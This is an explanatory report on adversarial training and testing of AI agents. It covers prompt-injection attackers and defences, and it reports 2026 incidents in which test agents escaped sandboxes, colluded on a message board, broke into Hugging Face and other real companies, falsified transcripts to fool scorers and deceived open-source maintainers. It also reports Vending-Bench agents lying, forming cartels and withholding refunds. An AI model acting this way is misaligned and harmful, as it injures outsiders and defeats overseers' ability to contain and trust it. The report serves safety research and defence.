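| Training on chosen positions | KataGo's developers added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training | 91% |
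| Repeated adversarial training | Researchers trained an adversary and then KataGo, in turn, for nine rounds | 81% |
| A different network | Researchers trained a new program built on a vision transformer, in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% |

The first two defences helped against attacks the program had already met, but none of the three withstood the new adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variants of the ring. Over nine rounds of training, KataGo had evidently learned to recognise particular rings but not the general rule for when a ring of stones is in danger.

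The third defence used a transformer to test whether the weakness came from using a convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, which might make it bad at judging a group that winds across the whole board. A transformer can relate distant points directly. It was vulnerable to the same kind of attack, so the fault probably does not lie in one network design. However, both kinds of program learned mainly by playing themselves, and self-play may rarely produce such ring-shaped groups.

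Go should be a favourable case for defenders because it has three advantages that an AI office assistant lacks: the rules are fixed, it is always clear who won, and the program plays far better than any human.

### Why old attacks are a poor test

Adversarial training produces a low success rate for known attacks whether or not it removes the underlying weakness. Suppose a target has 20 separate weaknesses, and a search finds the five that are easiest to exploit. After training repairs those five, the old attacks succeed 0% of the time, but a new search could still find any of the other 15.

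The repair may still have been useful, because the remaining weaknesses could take much longer to find. A tester can measure this by freezing the repaired target, training a new adversary against it, and reporting how much computation or how many attempts the adversary needed. If the first search took 1,000 attempts and the second takes 100,000, the repair has made a successful attack a hundred times harder to find, as measured by attempts. If the second search also takes 1,000, the developer has only replaced one weakness with another that is just as easy to find.

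The new adversary also has to know about the defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of an "adaptive" attack that researchers often confuse. In one, the attacker knows which defence the target uses, and in the other, it repeatedly queries the target and revises its attack. An attacker can do either without the other, and a serious test should allow both.

### Language-model attackers and defenders

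Developers of language models now use trained attackers in much the same way. In December 2025, OpenAI described one in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages for its user.

OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections for this agent. The model can test a draft attack in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and then revise the draft and try again. Real attackers would not normally see that reasoning, so OpenAI's model has an advantage over them. In one example, the model planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

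OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found. The company still expected that prompt injection, like scams, would never be fully solved. This fits the evidence from Go, where newly trained adversaries defeated each repair.

Joint training updates the attacker and defender together, so neither trains for long against an outdated opponent. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model alternate between writing harmful requests and answering them, while a second model judged the result. This produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender, and more robust defenders than training against a fixed attacker. However, a model that plays both roles may have the same blind spots in each, and so may never write the attack it is least able to resist.

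*AutoPI* (2026) lists several other trained attackers for prompt injection. GPT-Red learns by self-play, and another attacker trains against increasingly robust targets until it can attack leading models. Raising the difficulty gradually avoids groups of attempts that all fail. According to *AutoPI*, most earlier attackers were designed for a high success rate with few queries, not for variety.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

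He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often also supplies better training material. They ran two automatic attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks and saved every prompt injection that worked. They then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation, in which the model learned to copy what it had done on the same task when there was no attack.

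The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from another benchmark. One attack used prepared text, and the other two revised their text over roughly 250 attempts per task. The last two columns show the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often.

| Model and attacker | Practice tasks broken | Attacks collected | Worst rate after reinforcement learning | Worst rate after imitation |
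|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith broke more tasks and collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only one of the four gaps is large, so this result is not decisive. With 40 tasks, each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, which means RL-Hammer's collection did better by eight, one and two tasks, and PISmith's by one. If the two results were independent samples, a gap of eight or more tasks in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

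The agents trained on more attacks were "easier to hijack" only in comparison with agents trained on fewer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Training on either collection therefore probably made that model harder to hijack. Still, the experiment gives developers reason to doubt that a larger collection of attacks is necessarily a better one.

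He and colleagues favour duplication as the explanation. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by reusing it on task after task. Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but these were based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

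To identify the techniques behind the attacks' wording, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful attack diverted the agent. They converted the explanations into vectors and used a statistical method to find a small set of basic techniques that could be combined to reproduce them. Another model then rated how fully these techniques explained attacks from outside the collection, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to run from 0 to 1.

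If an attacker keeps discovering new techniques, this score should rise as its collection grows. Despite thousands of further successes, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early rounds.

This is good evidence of repetition, but weaker evidence that repetition caused the difference in defence. Both collections stopped adding variety, so the plateau alone cannot explain why one was worse than the other. The score also depends on language models' judgments and on a single family of outside attacks. A more direct test would keep the number of training attacks fixed and vary only the number of techniques.

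The remedy that He and colleagues propose is to reward new techniques. Their own attacker, part of a system called PIPETTE, receives the extra reward

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi \times (1 - \text{ES})$$

where Φ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and ES is the share of the attack that known techniques explain. A successful attack that is 90% explained earns 0.1, while one that is 20% explained earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. The system rebuilds its list of techniques at intervals and keeps the old ones, because otherwise the attacker could return to a forgotten trick and earn the reward again. The stored populations described earlier guard against the same thing.

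PIPETTE's score on the outside attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Zorz reports that prepared attacks succeeded against the agents it trained less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers that kept revising their text succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so persistence does not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who published only the lower figure would mislead readers about what a persistent attacker could do.

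### Performance lost in training

An agent that stops working whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack but not very useful. This is a particular problem with prompt injection, because the hostile text usually appears alongside information the agent needs. An assistant can refuse a user's harmful request, but if the request is hidden in an invoice, the assistant still has to read the invoice.

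He and colleagues measured the cost on 97 tasks without any attack.

| Model and training attacks | Tasks completed before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

Imitation gave the lowest hijacking rates in every comparison, but it also reduced the agents' ability the most. The Llama agents trained this way completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. Some of their apparent resistance may come from being less able to carry out any long task, including the attacker's.

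Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 if the agent finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. This reward penalises excessive caution, which is probably why the agents kept more of their ability. But an agent that ignores the attack and then stops too early gets the same 0 as one that sends the attacker a password, so the score does not identify the mistake or the step where it happened.

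PIPETTE tries to solve this by giving feedback on individual tokens and by having the agent check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the ordinary tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) for the original. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but there is no sign of a loss either. The severe trade-off in the table is therefore avoidable, at least for small models on this benchmark.

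### Dishonesty in a simulated business

Training against adversaries can also change how an agent treats everyone else. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In the Arena version, several agents compete.

Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. He says that Anthropic attributed this to training Claude in business and to training it to resist adversarial agents, and that the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

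Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is more cautious. It discusses Vending-Bench 2, the single-business version, and describes Opus 4.7's training as focused on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". This training "inadvertently contributed" to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so Anthropic removed it. Because Anthropic removed both parts together, the result doesn't show whether the business training, the robustness training or the combination caused the behaviour.

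Separating the two causes would take at least four versions of one model: one with both kinds of training, one with each kind alone, and one with neither. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 provide at most the versions with both and with neither, and they may differ in other ways too. Either cause is plausible, because an agent rewarded for profit may learn that lying raises profit, and an agent that practises against cheats may come to treat every supplier as a cheat.

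*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price-fixing, though less often than earlier models. The model no longer lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The post traces the trend back to Opus 4.6, so the problem predates Opus 4.7.

Alongside this improvement, Opus 4.8 fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals with other agents than Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 ended the year with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. At the lower "High" setting, they ended with $5,787 and $7,971, respectively.

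The larger gap overstates the effect of removing the training. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot useful information as a result. The second comparison, a fall of about 27%, is probably closer to the training's effect, though other differences between the models may have contributed to it too.

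Without Anthropic's additional safeguards, Opus 4.8 was also somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7. The safeguards closed the gap in practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the removed training is the likely reason for the difference. His explanation is an inference, but it fits the increase in successful scams.

The misconduct returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. In one run it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on new business training that would preserve honesty, but these results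 alone do not show whether that training or some other change caused the misconduct to return.

GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds in the same competition and still won. An agent can evidently do well against rivals without cheating its customers, so a developer need not accept dishonesty to get an agent that resists adversaries.

Anderson doubts that adding a judge to penalise lies and cartels during training would be enough to prevent them. As long as misconduct brings more reward, an agent has an incentive to hide it from the judge, and several agents might learn to hide it together. He also worries that training agents to resist manipulation could make them resist changes to their goals, even by people with the authority to change them.

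## Adversarial tests that harmed outsiders

Adversarial testing can harm people who are not involved in it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests, and agents in a British government test tried to deceive open-source programmers.

The testers wanted to measure how well a model could attack computers, not to find weaknesses in another agent, so these were not adversarial agents in the sense used so far. Most of the adversaries in earlier sections could not have caused such harm. The Go adversary could only place stones or pass, and Zhang and Yang's attackers could only send messages inside a simulation.

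An adversary that tests an agent with real tools can be much more like the 2026 cases. Its goal is to attack, and it may need a browser or a command line to reach its target. Testers often remove its refusals or pick a model that has few, as Dreadnode did. They may also run many copies at once, which makes an escape more likely. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of the test environment, the probability that at least one finds a way out is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

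Containment means the technical limits that keep a test's effects inside the test environment. In the general formula, the adversary chooses from a set Π of permitted policies. In Go, the rules of the game automatically restrict the adversary to Π. An agent with a general-purpose computer can do many things its testers never meant to permit, so the testers have to enforce Π themselves.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

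ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, tests whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in isolated environments with no direct internet access and got software packages from a server inside OpenAI's network.

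From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that users of other services had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 production workers in its dataset service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored material in an account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

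OpenAI had received several warnings:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed.
- By 26 May, agents were leaving each other messages on the server and had used it to get online. An internal team noticed some of this.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop.
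- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Agents were online again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs, which is fair for May and June. In July OpenAI acted, but it closed particular routes and still relied on the same kind of server.

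Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. During its busiest period, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board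 joined in. According to their recorded reasoning, the agents recognised that the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

Impossible tasks contributed a great deal to this, because agents looked for a way to cheat when they could not succeed honestly. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

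The two reports differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This matters for prevention because keeping the answers offline would not stop agents seeking information about the scorer. Neither account describes an intention to damage the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, reached a similar view.

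OpenAI has since stopped work with the research model's family, withdrawn ExploitGym and removed the package server from the test environment. It now requires high-risk agent code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network limits. Automatic monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

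OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so the duty to pause may matter more than the faster warning. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine its planned fixes, so the evidence for those fixes still comes only from the company.

### One contractor and four developers

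OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all in tests built by the contractor Irregular. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

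Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It reached real computers instead, and the three Claude models reacted differently to signs that the computers were real.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
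| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company | Suspected that the internet was real, then wrongly decided that it was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is plausible for the early part of each run, because Claude had been told that nothing it could reach was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after realising that this was false. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it took the computer's 2026 date as evidence that the environment was staged. Anthropic accepts that the model's behaviour fell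 short. The newest model behaved best, but three unplanned incidents are too few to establish a trend.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

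The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

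Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in a test, much as Opus 4.7 had. Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third-party service after a misconfiguration at Irregular gave it internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to software developer Willison's blog (2026).

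Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the cases disclosed by August to a single test scenario, in which the name chosen for a fictional company matched a real web domain. This conflicts with Anthropic's account, which describes three scenarios, only one of which involved a shared name. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a common cause still count as separate incidents. He also points out that Irregular gives no dates or criteria that outsiders could use to check its improvements.

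The open connection may have been deliberate. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on how such tests should run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If so, a correct configuration file would not have been enough, because the developer and the contractor had different ideas of what was correct.

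Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding manual review, and it plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and recheck fictional names before every run. Rechecking is useful because someone may register a name as a domain after an earlier check. Limiting the test's network access would protect that person even if the recheck missed the name.

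### Open internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, each of which had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It expected the agents to attack only the simulated network, but it neither enforced this limit nor stated it in their instructions.

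In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

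Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm, though AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. A reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the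 public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment.

Willison finds the attacks entirely unsurprising because AISI had switched off the filters and left the network open. That set-up did make attacks on real targets possible, but it explains less well why an agent invented people to deceive a maintainer, which nobody had asked it to do. AISI points to the difficulty of the task and to faulty instructions that made the intended solution look impossible in some runs. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

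AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block actions, checks that each task is solvable, and detailed network limits for its cyber tests. It already used such limits in all its other evaluations.

AISI had to stop its runs as soon as it discovered that the agents were attacking real people. If the outsiders had been simulated too, it could have let the attacks finish and counted them. A completely sealed test can measure whether an agent respects its scope only if it includes simulated bystanders as well as permitted targets.

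### Safeguards and their cost in realism

The incidents had different causes, so no single safeguard would have prevented them all. The table lists the main safeguards and the failures each addresses.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated targets and bystanders | Agents attacked real companies and people | Simulated networks and people are simpler than real ones |
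| Enforced network limits | Agents reached the internet through an open connection or a shared server | Agents cannot look things up or download tools as a real attacker would |
| Explicit scope | Instructions did not rule out real targets | Real attackers have no such rules, so the test may understate what a model can do |
| Live monitoring | Incidents went unnoticed for days or months | Little, unless agents notice it and change their behaviour |
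| Stop rules | Staff saw an alert and let the run continue | Some long attacks end before their outcome is clear |
| Staged exposure | Agents had powerful tools, no filters and many copies at once | Early stages reveal little about rare behaviour |
| Notice to those affected | Organisations did not know that anyone had broken in | None |

Irregular gives the main argument against strict network limits. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may make a model look less dangerous than it is, and the developer may then release it with weak safeguards. Testers can reduce this risk without opening the whole internet by supplying a stored copy of selected websites or allowing connections to a short list of approved addresses. OpenAI now lets high-risk agents use only a cached internet service, and only for specific tasks. A stored copy will still lack some pages that an attacker would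 want.

Limits work best in layers that do not share a weakness. If two layers each fail in 1 test out of 100 and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 test out of 10,000. But if both let agents reach the same package server, a flaw in that server can defeat both at once, and the second layer adds almost no protection. The problem is worse when agents share what they find, because a flaw discovered by one can then be used by all.

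Network limits also make monitoring much easier. Irregular explains that a normal cybersecurity test is already full of attacks. It says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs go out of scope. A monitor that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. But if the environment is supposed to be sealed, any connection to an outside address is a fault, so the monitor does not have to judge the agent's intent.

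The records must also be out of the agents' reach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, to mislead the scorer. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but investigators could check transcripts against a separate log of network traffic.

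Clear instructions take little effort to write and probably help keep agents in scope. Anthropic thinks Claude would likely not have gone online if its instructions had explained which systems were in scope. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its normal product software and instructions could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew they were out of scope. Testers should therefore state the scope and enforce it separately. They should also avoid telling an agent that everything is simulated unless they have checked, because a false assurance gives the agent a reason to treat real people as part of the simulation.

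Staged exposure means starting with few copies, short runs, limited tools and the usual filters, then relaxing one condition at a time. OpenAI found that agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to use the message board, which suggests that run length should have its own stage. The method is slow, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. Early stages can also miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1 run out of 10,000, there is a 97% chance that it won't appear in a first stage of 300 runs, so passing an early stage is no reason to drop the network limits in a later one.

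Notifying affected organisations doesn't make a test less realistic, but it can damage the tester's reputation and expose it to legal claims. The Record contrasts AISI's detailed report with Irregular's, which mentions that the affected parties were notified but gives no dates or names. METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents as well. According to The Decoder, the researchers would determine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests shorter initial ones that would make the basic facts public sooner.

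### Legal duties and permission

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they cover an internal prototype like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

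Only a system's owner can authorise an attack on it, even if a developer has a duty to test its model. OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own servers, and Irregular on its simulated companies, but neither could consent for Hugging Face or for a stranger whose domain name matched a fictional one. The affected parties had not agreed to be targets. According to The Record, the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. In August it was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation.

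Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases because it was written for human intruders. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access. The testers say they neither knew nor intended that their agents would break into outside systems. That defence is weaker for anyone who repeats a test after a warning. A civil claim for negligence would depend on whether the tester took reasonable care rather than on intent, and a court could find plenty of evidence in the published reports of what reasonable care involves.

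Some American politicians want binding rules for the tests themselves. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, and described misconfigured test environments as unacceptable when the stakes are so high. Containment rules would complement the EU's duty to test, since requiring more adversarial testing without them could lead to more accidents.

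Other measures aim to protect testers. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines partly by the care taken to avoid harm. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue independent researchers who follow agreed rules, and not to suspend their accounts. Such a promise would help outsiders test a company's model without its invitation. But a company can waive only its own claims, so a researcher whose agent broke into someone else's server would still be liable to the server's owner.

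## How testing agents can be hijacked, reused or mistaken for attackers

A testing agent can cause problems even when it stays within its scope. Its target may take control of it, or outsiders may reuse its attacks. It may test a target less aggressively if both run on the same model. Other agents in a shared system may also mistake the test for a real attack and retaliate.

### Targets that take over their testers

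An adversarial agent has to read its target's output to choose its next move. If the agent runs on a language model, the target can hide instructions in that output, so prompt injection works against attackers too.

Most of the evidence comes from penetration testing, which means attacking computer systems with permission to find their weaknesses. T Y and Nath (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that the usual safeguards for language models are designed for chats in which a person supervises, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. But a penetration-testing agent works with little supervision, reads material that an adversary may control, and turns its output into commands.

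Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried 14 kinds of prompt injection on CAI, a testing agent from Alias Robotics, the company where Mayoral-Vilches works. A malicious web server sent the injections in its replies. Without guardrails, 128 of 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. With new guardrails, none did. The guardrails faced only the same 14 kinds of attack, so this result is weak evidence that they would stop others. The researchers call the protection fragile. *AgentShield* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew the defence could get past all 12 systems tested.

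The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (July 2026) showed that the problem extends to agents asked only to inspect code. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf took a copy of an open-source library and added files that made a malicious program look like part of the library's routine checks. They then asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to check the copy for security problems. The agents ran the program on the user's machine without asking for approval.

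The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The AI Now Institute reports repeated success but gives no success rate. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the attack requires an optional mode in which software approves commands it classifies as safe, that the attack stops once the program has run, and that nobody has reported criminals using it.

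Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that no change to the model can fix this, because language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. They advise against letting any agent read untrusted material if it can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. They do not think isolated environments or human approval are enough, because isolation software has its own flaws and people tire of checking every command. An attack that works on four models is good evidence that they share a weakness, but it cannot prove that the weakness is permanent.

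Eljan Mahammadli of the security vendor Polygraf AI agrees that training will not remove the flaw but disputes the conclusion. He argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* that the danger comes from giving one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems. A developer can separate these. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly suggests that careful design may keep an agent secure even if its model is vulnerable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that fixed limits on an agent's actions give strong guarantees but make the agent less flexible.

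The best evidence for separation comes from *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), which presents a honeypot, a fake service meant to attract attackers. The honeypot adapts its replies to an attacking agent and eventually asks for the agent's own access key as if the key were part of the attack. Eight testing agents, each with two models, attacked it three times per model. The honeypot obtained a key in 9 of the 48 runs. All 9 were among the 12 runs that used CAI or another agent called PentestAgent, although CAI's instructions told the model to look for malicious content in replies.

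Three other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, recognised the trick and refused. A sixth, Strix, could not have handed over the key even if its model had agreed, because its tools ran in an isolated environment without access to the key. Opus 4.8 refused this request but was deceived by AI Now's disguised program, which suggests that a model's refusal depends on how well the attacker hides the request. Strix's protection does not depend on the disguise, but it would fail if the attacker could break out of the isolated environment.

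Some defenders deliberately plant instructions to hijack attacking agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, which runs fake services with obvious weaknesses. When an agent exploits one, Mantis adds hidden instructions to the reply. These either send the agent through an endless series of fake folders or make it give the defender control of the attacker's computer. With a fake file server, the second version succeeded in 148 of 150 runs against agents using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old, and the much lower rate in the AgentTrap experiment suggests that some newer ones are harder to fool.

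Mantis treats exploiting a fake service as proof of malicious intent. But an authorised tester would exploit it too, and all three agents in the Mantis experiments were based on published testing tools. A company that installs such a defence and then hires a tester could end up attacking the tester's computer. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* confined its experiments to isolated machines because striking back raises legal and ethical problems. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses ordinary fake files and passwords instead of hidden instructions, which can reveal an intruder without taking over its computer.

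A target can also mislead a testing agent without giving it instructions. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered some of a vulnerable web application's replies before the agent saw them. The vulnerability remained, and the agent could still find real evidence of it another way. The researchers ran 225 pairs of tests with five models, using true replies in one test of each pair and altered replies in the other.

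In one task, the altered replies made successful attacks on a database look like failures. The agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching tests with unaltered replies, but no model produced a properly supported finding. In another task, a second login would reveal the missing evidence. The agents found that evidence in 45 of 75 tests and reported it correctly in 44 of those. Taking more actions therefore doesn't guarantee a sound result, and a report that lists no flaws may only mean that the target's replies misled the tester.

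The damage that a hostile target can do depends largely on the tester's permissions.

| Permission | What the target could gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run commands on the user's computer | Control of that computer | AI Now's demonstration, Mantis |
| Read access keys | The keys | 9 of 48 runs with AgentTrap |
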